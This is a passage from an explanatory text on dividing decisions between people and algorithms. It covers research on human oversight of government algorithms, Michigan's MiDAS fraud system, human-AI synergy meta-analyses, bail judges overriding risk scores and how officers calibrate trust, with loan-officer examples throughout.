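Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator if that was impractical. She noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training has to teach general strategies. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work. A lender could keep its officers in practice more cheaply by using the random sample of easy applications that guards against the algorithm's confident mistakes, provided that they decide each file before they see the algorithm's answer.

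### Dekker and Woods on dividing by relative strengths

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study how people work with complex technology, reject the whole method of dividing work by comparing the strengths of people and machines. They argue that the method assumes substitution, meaning that a machine can take over one function while everything else stays the same. They think this assumption is false because people adapt their skills and routines to the machine. A better list of strengths would not help, since people's strengths are not fixed. When a bank uses a computer for arithmetic, its officers stop doing sums and may become worse at spotting an implausible figure.

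*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the criticism to the discipline Fitts helped found. From the beginning, that discipline used training, design and automation to make people perform more reliably, like the machines it compared them with.

Dekker and Woods replace the question of "who does what" with "How do we make them get along together?" This means designing the person and the software to work as an interdependent team, in which each can keep track of what the other is doing. People should be able to see what the software is doing and redirect it easily. Bainbridge had earlier argued, similarly, that people must know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or they will have the same troubles as a human team without clear responsibilities.

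A lender that divides the work by strengths might have its program calculate a score and show the loan officer a 71. A lender that designs for interdependence might also show her that the score depends mostly on a payment missed in March and that the program could not match the employer's name to any register. She could then correct the record and run the score again. She might also get a warning when the program is about to send her 60 files instead of the usual 20.

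This advice is harder to apply than a list. Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the ten-level scale, objected that nobody had yet defined human–machine cooperation in terms designers can use. Even with a good display, someone still has to choose whether the officer or the program makes the final decision. *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) keeps the allocation of functions but, following an earlier review, treats it as a search through alternative arrangements and the trade-offs between them, including their effects on job design and trust.

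Studies that Bainbridge cites show why a designer would have to run such a search in practice. In one, a system performed worse with computer help because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer was extra work. In another, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but an autopilot improved performance in a busy cockpit simulator. The Swedish mammography trial, a modern example of the same approach, compared two complete ways of reading mammograms by how many cancers each found and missed. It did not first have to establish whether the radiologists or the program read better.

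### Green's case against oversight as a safeguard

Governments often assume that an algorithm is acceptable if a person oversees it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 documents that require or recommend such oversight: 23 passed or proposed laws, 8 pieces of policy guidance, and 10 documents about risk scores used in American criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by their main requirement and found a weakness in each approach.

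| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | The EU's data-protection regulation | An agency can escape the restriction by adding a person who approves everything |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | The developer of COMPAS tells staff to override scores where appropriate | People tend to override good advice and follow bad advice |
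| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines it precisely, and its usual ingredients do not reliably help |

Green says the first flaw in these policies is a lack of evidence that people can oversee algorithms. London police had full authority to disagree with a facial recognition system, but they judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges have the same authority and err in the other direction, often overriding a score's recommendation to release a defendant. Among defendants with the same score, they are often harsher to those who are Black.

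The usual requirements for meaningful oversight do not solve the problem either. Policies generally require that reviewers be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong, and one in which people who could see how a model worked became worse at noticing its errors. Reviewers also give more weight to whatever the algorithm measures. In simulated cases, judges and law students attached more importance to risk when they were shown a risk score. People still tend to defer to automated systems even after training and instructions to check them.

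Green acknowledges that the evidence is mixed. Staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. His broad claim that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms therefore describes a tendency across studies, and an agency could be an exception, though it would have to show a good record of oversight.

The second flaw is that requiring oversight makes poor systems look safe. When Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in 2016, it relied on their discretion to protect defendants from the tool's errors. It then upheld the defendant's sentence because it found that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green thinks this reasoning defeats itself, because a score that never changes a sentence can't improve any, which leaves no reason to use it.

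Oversight also shifts blame from the people who build and adopt a system to the people who use it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. Yet the chief and the companies had chosen to put the system into use, and the chief himself said that it was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green adds that even perfect reviewers would not fix a system whose purpose is unjust, and that by removing its errors they would make the system harder to argue against.

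### Green's alternative

Green would replace this reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify in writing its choice to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions before adopting it. He would ban some uses outright, and suggests police facial recognition as a candidate. For other uses, the agency would have to consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, judged by open and rigorous tests on that task.

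These two considerations set a default for each of four cases. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most or all of the deciding. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people decide alone. In the two mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency may use the algorithm only as far as rigorous research shows it helps.

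If the plan includes a human reviewer, the agency also needs evidence that the review works. Green proposes that developers first run quick experiments with members of the public, then test the system with the professionals who would use it, but not yet on real cases. He would assume that oversight fails until the agency shows otherwise. After adopting the system, the agency would keep monitoring, for instance by recording overrides and checking them for racial disparities.

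The agency then publishes its report and cannot use the algorithm until the public or an elected body has reviewed and approved it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar procedure for surveillance technology. City departments must report the proposed use and its likely effects, and the council discusses the report at an open meeting before voting. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests extending the notice-and-comment process already used for new regulations.

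This proposal requires more evidence for a new algorithm than for the people it would assist or replace. If officials already make many mistakes, a long approval process lets those mistakes continue. Green notes, however, that an agency can reform how it makes decisions without using an algorithm.

### Michigan's fraud-detection system

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to detect fraudulent benefit claims. The program compared what claimants reported with what their employers reported. It created some of the mismatches itself, because it could spread a person's earnings evenly over three months. When it did, someone who had worked for the first few weeks and claimed benefits later appeared to have done both at once.

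In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described what happened next. At that stage of the case, it had to accept the claimants' account as true. MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. Anyone who failed to answer within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back with interest and a penalty of up to four times their value, and it took the money from people's wages and tax refunds. Many learned of the accusation only when the agency took their money, after the time for an appeal had passed. The court held that the claimants had plausibly alleged that officials violated their right to due process.

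The agency stopped making fully automated findings of fraud in 2015 and later reviewed its past cases. Robert Charette (2018) reports the results of that official review in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*.

| How the agency reached the finding of fraud | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

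Findings that staff had handled were wrong about half as often, which is some evidence that staff helped, but the two groups may have contained different kinds of case. For example, staff may have mostly handled claimants who had answered the questionnaire, which would have given them more information. The review also covered only findings of fraud, so the table gives the share of accusations that were false and leaves out any claimants whom staff had cleared. Even so, an agency has no working safeguard if 44 of every 100 people it accuses are wrongly accused.

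A better reviewer might not have fixed the problem. If a claimant never saw the questionnaire, the file showed a mismatch and no reply, and a careful official could still have reached the wrong answer. The matching rule, the dormant accounts, the short deadline and the decision to treat a missing reply as guilt combined to produce the fault. A small trial of the complete procedure would have exposed it. If 85 per cent of automated findings were wrong, an official who telephoned 20 of the accused would, on average, have found 17 false accusations. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed victims to seek damages from the state, which later agreed to pay 20 million dollars.

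### Conditions for effective human review

Defenders of human review reply that most of the failures in Green's survey involve badly designed review. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat oversight as a job that an organisation has to create by appointing particular people, training them and giving them the time and means to intervene. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, draw on a philosophical account with similar conditions, in which an effective overseer can change the outcome, knows enough to recognise a problem, is in control of herself (not exhausted, for example) and wants to do the job properly.

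For a lender, these come down to four conditions that it can check.

| Condition | What the officer needs | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Role | A named duty to review, and a clear idea of which errors to look for | Each officer assumes that someone else is checking |
| Competence | Training, regular unaided practice, and information beyond the score | She passes test files that contain known errors |
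| Authority | Power to change the result without having to fear for her position | She must justify every override but no agreement |
| Time | Long enough to read the file, and breaks | She approves files faster than anyone could read them |

Faas and colleagues observed people working under poor conditions in workshops where experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as concentrating on borderline grades or looking for the kinds of mistake the system tended to make. The workshops recorded how participants felt about each approach, not how many errors it caught, so the preferred methods still need to be tested for accuracy.

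Even experts feel pressure to take shortcuts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who supervise programs that write code. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, because reading all of it was too hard. All 17 were experienced users, and 12 worked at the same large company, so less experienced reviewers elsewhere may well do worse.

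Green thinks some improvement is possible. He cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. The Swedish radiologists did something like this when they finished their own reading before displaying the program's marks. But Green doubts whether any design can overcome the mismatch Bainbridge identified, in which an organisation asks people to check a system chosen because it outperforms them.

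The two sides are closer than they appear, because Green uses "human oversight" only for a person's judgement at the moment of a particular decision. Gaube and colleagues also count the developer who watches for a gradual fall in accuracy and the compliance officer who can order the organisation to retrain the system. Either of these could have noticed that MiDAS was accusing thousands of innocent people, which an official reading one file at a time could not. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three aims of oversight, from least to most demanding: taking over when a system breaks down, catching its individual errors, and making the person and the system together perform better than either alone. A lender should therefore decide which of these it wants before it judges whether the review works. Gaube and colleagues concede that researchers do not yet fully understand what makes oversight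 effective, so meeting all four conditions is a reason to expect a good test result, but the arrangement still needs to be tested.

### A default while testing goes on

A lender that accepts this argument must still decide applications before it has test results, which could take years to come in. By a standard calculation, it would need roughly 2,500 applications under each arrangement for an 80 per cent chance of telling an error rate of 3.4 per cent from one of 5 per cent. Testing four arrangements would take about 10,000 applications. A small parole board might never have enough cases of its own, but it could pool its results with other boards if they all used the same procedure.

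So the lender needs a provisional division, and the methods that Dekker and Woods reject are one way to find it. Error rates and the costs of errors can help the lender decide which arrangements to test, even if they cannot predict which will work best. Green's grid is also provisional, since it gives the decision to people in three of its four boxes until research supports something else.

If splitting the loans really does produce 34 errors per 1,000 and the officer alone produces 50, that default leads a lender with 12,000 applications a year to make 192 extra mistakes for every year it waits. If the split would turn out worse because the officers lose their skill, waiting prevents mistakes. The lender can limit both risks by starting with decisions it can reverse. It could, for example, grant a loan in April to an applicant it wrongly refused in March, but a claimant who has lost wages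 and a tax refund to a false accusation may have lost a home by the time anyone corrects it.

Detecting a large failure also takes far fewer cases than detecting a small difference. Twenty telephone calls would have been enough in Michigan, and a lender can make similar checks in the first week while it collects the thousands of cases that a finer comparison needs. It then has to repeat the comparison when the software changes. It also has to do so when experienced officers retire, because successors who did not learn the work by deciding ordinary loans may not review the program as well.

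## Whether a person and an algorithm together decide better than either alone

Researchers have compared people, algorithms and the two together in hundreds of experiments, which an organisation can use as a starting point for testing whole arrangements. The combination achieves augmentation if a person does better with an algorithm than alone, and synergy if the pair also does better than the algorithm alone.

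The four views differ over synergy, where a person and an algorithm together decide better than either alone. If a loan officer working with a program reliably beat the program, the lender could keep her on every loan without losing accuracy, and the only cost would be her pay. Defenders of human decisions would then have little left to dispute with people who want the fewest errors. If the program does better without her, each human decision sacrifices some accuracy, and someone has to argue that the applicant's claim to a human decision justifies the extra mistakes. Triage assigns each file to either the officer or the program, so its defenders don't need synergy. Those who would test whole arrangements expect the answer to depend on how the officer and the program work together.

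### Two meta-analyses

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and both together. Because the experiments used different measures, such as accuracy, error and quality, the researchers converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. Suppose officers judging 100 test files get 70 right on average, and officers who use a program get 75. If the typical spread is 10, g is 0.5.

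People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. On the test files, that would mean about six more right answers than the officers alone, and about two fewer than the better of the officers and the program.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). Their October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

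| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% confidence interval for that figure | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
| Results behind that figure | 370, from 106 experiments | 171, from 54 experiments |

The change from −0.23 to −0.35 is weak evidence that combinations have got worse, because the intervals overlap and the newer figure shrinks to −0.20 without eight experiments that had unusual results. The more important finding is that the same pattern appeared twice, in different studies of different kinds of AI. But the newer synergy figure is based on far fewer than the full 1,955 results, because fewer than one in ten came from an experiment that also tested the AI alone.

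The comparison is also demanding because the researchers identified the better of the two after seeing the scores. A lender that has tested neither its officers nor its program might choose the worse one.

In both analyses, more than 90 per cent of the variation in results comes from real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular loan office. In the 2024 analysis, the most important factor was whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

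One study in that analysis ran the same experiment on different tasks. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI again 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer. If so, a lender and a program are most likely to do better together than either would alone where the lender already decides well and so needs the program least.

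The type of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as a loan officer does, the 2024 figure was −0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the figure was +0.19, but the researchers had only 34 such results and could not rule out a true effect of zero.

The division of labour may also matter. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, too few for a firm conclusion. The 2026 analysis found more augmentation and more synergy where people and AI divided the labour in some way, for example by handling different sub-tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory. They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the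 work may differ from the others in other ways. The finding also concerns dividing a task into parts, while triage divides whole cases. Still, it gives the lender a reason to try having the officer telephone employers while the program estimates risk, instead of asking both to judge the same file.

AI agents did almost all of the 2026 analysis. They screened 15,495 records, selected 2,403 papers for a full reading, and extracted the numbers from the 420 they accepted. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an AI model from a different developer re-checked random samples of the same size. Its decisions matched 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of those made after a full reading, and it found no errors in the averages, spreads or sample sizes. The researchers regard their own checks as only a sanity check, and they warn that different models may make the same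 mistakes. They also found that smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which could mean that small experiments with disappointing results went unpublished.

### Experiments without feedback

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (December 2025, revised August 2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues argue that these experiments underestimate people because they give them no chance to learn. They went back to the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Participants typically had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never found out which answers were right, so they had little way to learn where the AI was reliable.

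Only 10 of the 74 papers included experiments in which participants were told the right answers as they went along. The table gives the estimated synergy with and without this feedback, on the g scale, with 95 per cent credible intervals in brackets.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Experiments where the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

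The pattern makes sense because a person who sees both an explanation and the right answer can learn which explanations go with mistakes, while an explanation alone may only make the AI more persuasive. But both estimates with feedback are compatible with zero, and the one for explained answers comes from only 24 results. No experiment in the set varied whether participants got feedback, so some other feature of the experiments that gave it could explain the pattern. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

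They also note that feedback helps most when it is accurate and prompt. Feedback on loans is slow and incomplete, but a lender could train its officers on the files of past borrowers and reveal the outcome after each one.

### How many errors a person must catch

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out exactly what synergy requires. For each case they record whether the person's first judgement, the algorithm's answer and the final decision were each right. They call the eight possible combinations reliance patterns.

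The table shows all eight with two sets of figures. The first comes from 12 radiologists who classified knee lesions on MRI scans with advice from a simulated AI system. Its figures are per 100 readings, rounded so that they add up. The second covers 100 invented loans.

| Person's first judgement | Algorithm | Final decision | Knee scans | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 61 | 62 |
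| Right | Right | Wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 3 | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 15 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 6 |

In both columns, the person alone is right 76 times and the algorithm alone 80 times. With the algorithm, the radiologists got 77 right, more than they got alone but fewer than the algorithm did. The loan officer gets 84 right with the algorithm, more than either alone.

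The difference lies in the overrides. As in Grove and Meehl's arithmetic, only disagreements count, provided that nobody changes an answer on which the person and the algorithm agree. If a good override corrects a mistake and a bad one spoils a right answer, then

final right answers = algorithm's right answers + good overrides − bad overrides.

For the loans, this is 80 + 10 − 6 = 84. Campagner and colleagues use "human correction" to mean that good overrides outnumber bad ones. Algorithmic correction means that, when the person gives way, the algorithm is right more often than wrong. The officer gives way 16 times, and the algorithm is right in 12 of those cases. Campagner and colleagues prove that, as long as nobody changes an answer on which both agree, synergy occurs exactly when both conditions hold. If the algorithm alone is better than the person alone, human correction is enough,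 because a pair that beats the algorithm also beats the person.

People sometimes change an answer that they and the algorithm agree on. The radiologists did this in about 1 in 100 readings and did worse as a result. A person and an algorithm together therefore decide better than either alone only if the net gain from correcting each other exceeds the net loss from such changes.

The officer in the example could correct at most 14 of the algorithm's 20 errors, since she makes the other 6 herself. If she corrects 10, she must wrongly override fewer than 10 of its 80 right answers for the two together to do better than the algorithm alone. A more accurate algorithm has fewer errors to correct, so it takes fewer wrong overrides to cancel the gain. The next table shows this for an officer who corrects half of the algorithm's errors.

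| Algorithm's right answers per 1,000 loans | Errors she catches | Right answers she can spoil before the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 100 | 100, or 12.5% |
| 900 | 50 | 50, or 5.6% |
| 950 | 25 | 25, or 2.6% |
| 990 | 5 | 5, or 0.5% |

The earlier advice on broken-leg cases, to set a high threshold for overriding a formula, matters more as formulas improve. If an algorithm is right 99 per cent of the time, an officer who catches half of its errors must still leave about 199 of every 200 right answers alone to do better than the algorithm would by itself.

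Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven data sets in which clinicians recorded a first diagnosis, saw an AI system's advice and then made a final diagnosis. Synergy appeared in three of the seven, and in all three the clinicians were more accurate than the AI alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate and the clinicians' corrections did not improve on it. The 2024 meta-analysis found the same split. The largest gain came from a small data set in which seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays. They were right 79 per cent of the time alone and 88 per cent with an AI system that was right 78 per cent of the time.

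The researchers call the pattern in the four failures a "dominance trap". When an algorithm is clearly stronger, they argue, people rely on it too much and stop correcting its errors. Their own counts suggest instead that the clinicians relied on it too little. In all four failures, they usually stuck to their first diagnosis when the AI disagreed, from 68 per cent of the time with heart traces to 87 per cent with knee scans, even though the AI was more often right than they were. The experiments may have encouraged this by making them commit to an answer before they saw the advice. That procedure protects people from deferring too much, but it may also make them slower to change a wrong answer.

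Even when a person and an algorithm achieve synergy, it may not be worth the price to a lender. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that synergy is a relative measure. A pair that gets half its decisions wrong achieves it if the person and the algorithm each do worse alone. A pair can also do better overall but worse for a particular group, and the measure leaves out what the gain costs. In the loan example, the officer adds four right answers by reviewing 100 files. At 30 per review, those answers cost the lender 3,000, so the reviews are worthwhile only if an average error costs more than 750.

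### Outcomes that nobody observes

In the clinical experiments, the researchers could check each answer against a correct diagnosis. Outside such experiments, the decision often determines whether anyone learns the right answer. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. If a judge jails a defendant, nobody can observe whether he would have returned to court, and if a lender refuses an applicant, nobody can observe whether he would have repaid the loan.

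The obvious remedy, assuming that refused applicants would have defaulted as often as accepted ones with similar files, can badly mislead because it ignores what the officer knew beyond the files, which might be her advantage over the program. Suppose 100 applicants have identical files. An officer grants 80 loans, of which 8 default, and refuses the other 20 applicants. The program would grant all 100. If the 20 also defaulted at a rate of 10 per cent, the program's loans would produce 10 defaults. But if the officer refused those 20 because their employers told her they were about to lose their jobs, perhaps half would default, and the program's total would be 18.

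*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a further difficulty called omitted payoffs. A judge who sends someone to prison may be thinking of punishment or deterrence as well as the risk of another crime. Someone who scores that sentence only as a prediction of another crime will count mistakes that the judge never made.

### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

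Researchers have tested this question mostly on bail decisions, where both problems are smaller. In the courts that Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied in 2018, judges were legally supposed to consider only whether a defendant would flee or be arrested again. The courts also assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges released many more defendants than others.

Suppose judges A and B each get 100 similar defendants, and A releases 90 while B releases 80. The outcomes of everyone A released are known, so a researcher can use an algorithm to pick the 10 riskiest of them, treat those 10 as jailed, and count how many of the other 80 missed court. If 12 did, compared with 15 of the 80 B released, the algorithm chose better than B, and the researcher didn't have to guess what any jailed defendant would have done. The method doesn't work for defendants whom even the most lenient judge would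 jail, so Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about them.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that following their algorithm could cut crime, which here mostly meant failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7 per cent, or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48 per cent. They were too lenient with high-risk defendants facing minor charges and too harsh with low-risk defendants facing serious ones. A program trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it applied their habits more consistently.

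These results come from simulations that compare judges with an algorithm, and no court adopted the algorithm's choices. In 2024 Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic errors in predicting risk. Letting the algorithm make only the decisions on which judges made such errors was an improvement, but whether it was better to let the algorithm make every decision depended on how bad each kind of error was considered to be.

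To learn whether judges improve on an algorithm's recommendations, researchers have to examine the cases where judges override them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who received a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. When they overrode it, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain. The 90 per cent who did worse than the algorithm failed at what Campagner and colleagues call human correction, so the courts would have made fewer errors by holding them to the recommendation.

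The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. All the judges could see facts that the algorithm did not use, such as details of the current charge and the defendant's mental health. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the best judges used these facts well. They were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of how they will behave. The study included only 62 judges, so the successful tenth is about six people, and the results suggest what good overriding involves but are not yet enough to guide it.

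Following the algorithm more often wouldn't necessarily help the rest. A follow-up study, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), found that just before a re-election vote, judges were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Misconduct by defendants barely changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior.

Judges also respond to a recommendation for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail decisions made with and without a recommendation. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in borderline cases. She thinks the recommendation changed the consequences a judge could face for a decision. A judge who releases someone on official advice can presumably point to that advice if the person then offends.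 The effect of showing a loan officer a score may likewise depend on whom her manager blames for a default.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, suggests the opposite about whether the judge or the algorithm is better. Kosuke Imai and colleagues published a first analysis in 2023. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which Imai also worked on, analysed 1,891 cases with a new method. The judge chose between cash bail, which a person pays to be released, and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw risk scores and a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a formula based on age and criminal history.

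Random assignment makes it possible to estimate how the scores change the number of people given cash bail needlessly, even though nobody can observe how those people would have behaved on a signature bond. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 people, and an unknown number N in each would behave well on a signature bond. Without the scores, the judge gives signature bonds to 700 people, of whom 560 behave well. With the scores, the judge gives signature bonds to 720, of whom 580 behave well. The number given cash bail needlessly is N − 560 without the scores and N − 580 with them. Because people were assigned at random, N is about the same in both halves, so the scores spared about 20 people needless cash bail, whatever N is.

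In the real trial, the scores made little difference. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in about 75 per cent when the judge had. The judge's error rate did not change significantly for missing court, committing a new crime, or committing a new violent crime.

Following the formula alone would probably have been worse. No one in the trial received a decision from the formula alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate upper and lower limits for its errors. Those limits show that it would have led to needless cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did. How much that matters depends on how bad each kind of error is considered to be. For missed court dates, the data favour the judge if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed appearance. For violent crime, they favour the judge even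 if needless bail is only about a third as bad as releasing someone who goes on to be violent. The data did not clearly favour the formula at any ratio the researchers tried. When they gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, it too was harsher and less accurate than the judge.

The court in this trial therefore got neither augmentation nor synergy. The judge was better than the formula and gained nothing measurable from it, although the 2024 meta-analysis found synergy on average when the person was better than the algorithm. The analysis of the trial used interim data from about 40 per cent of the cases enrolled. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the version published in 2025 also found no effect, and they consider the trial large enough to have detected a substantial one.

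The trial doesn't refute the studies that favour algorithms, because it tested a different kind of algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues built a machine-learning model that found complicated patterns in the data, while the Wisconsin formula adds up a few weighted facts and then applies the county's own rules to produce a recommendation. A single judge also decided the cases in both halves of the trial, and that judge may resemble the best tenth of judges in Angelova and colleagues' study. To know which result applies to it, a court would have to compare its own judges with its own formula.

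Evidence from other courts also suggests that scores have had little effect so far. A 2019 review pooled 22 non-randomised studies and found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In Virginia, the influence of sentencing recommendations declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take this as a sign that judges are not coming to defer automatically, but it also suggests that a court can adopt an algorithm and still make nearly the same decisions as before.

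In the bail studies, the value of an override depended heavily on who made it, so a lender could let every officer recommend an override but give the final say to those whose past overrides were mostly right. By a standard calculation, it would need about 200 overrides with known outcomes to tell an officer who is right 60 per cent of the time from one who is guessing. But the lender learns the outcome of an override only when the override grants a loan. To judge officers' refusals, it would have to grant a random few of those loans anyway, starting with the smallest, and accept some defaults.

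## Whether decision-makers can match their trust to an algorithm's reliability

Nine in ten of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than the algorithm, which suggests that they could not tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. Knowing an algorithm's overall reliability does not give anyone that ability. Suppose a program recommends granting or refusing each of 100 loans and is right about 80 of them. An officer who always follows it gets 80 right. A second officer follows it in only 80 cases, chosen at random, because she thinks she should follow it as often as it is right. On average, she follows 64 of the 80 good recommendations and rejects 4 of the 20 bad ones. Rejecting a bad recommendation gives her the right answer, since there are only two options, so she gets 68 right.

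| Officer | Good recommendations followed, of 80 | Bad recommendations followed, of 20 | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every time | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Follows 80 at random | 64 | 16 | 68 |
| Follows 80, with some skill at spotting errors | 68 | 12 | 76 |
| Follows 80, with great skill at spotting errors | 76 | 4 | 92 |

The last three officers all follow the program 80 times in 100, so their reliance matches its average accuracy equally well, yet their scores range from 68 to 92. An officer who followed every recommendation would score 80. Because there are four good recommendations for every bad one, an officer scores more than that only if she rejects bad recommendations at more than four times the rate at which she rejects good ones. The officer who scores 76 rejects 40 per cent of the bad ones and 15 per cent of the good ones, so she has some skill at telling them apart,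 but she would score higher by following them all.

### How trust forms

An officer's first impression of a program usually comes from other people. *Trust, Automation Bias and Aversion* (Gsenger and Strle, 2021), a review that applies this research to credit scoring, describes an experiment in which people earned 5 dollars for each maze they solved within a minute and could pay 2 dollars for an algorithm's help. The researchers told one group nothing about the algorithm, another that it was 75 per cent accurate, a third that 54 per cent of other people used it, and a fourth that 70 per cent did. The algorithm's popularity persuaded people more than its accuracy did, although only the accuracy figure measured how well it worked.

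The participants who used the algorithm also performed worst. Their heart rates suggested they were making less mental effort, so they may have stopped checking the algorithm. But participants chose whether to buy help, and the weaker maze-solvers may have been keener to buy it.

Once the officer starts work, she can watch the program succeed and fail. Trust in an automated system tends to drop after its first failure and to recover slowly. A long run of successes raises trust, an effect psychologists call learned carelessness. Gsenger and Strle report that people miss malfunctions mostly in highly reliable systems and notice more of them in less dependable ones. If a program makes one mistake in 50 files, an officer who checks them all finds nothing wrong in 49, and she may reasonably wonder whether checking is worth the effort.

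Some evidence suggests that people follow advice more often when it is prominent on the screen, whether or not it is correct, but other evidence suggests that position makes little difference. Trust also depends on the kind of task. In another experiment that Gsenger and Strle describe, participants trusted algorithms and people equally for mechanical tasks, but trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed to need a human touch, such as scheduling staff.

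An officer can learn from all of this whether a program is generally good, but much less about which of today's files it got wrong.

### Algorithm aversion

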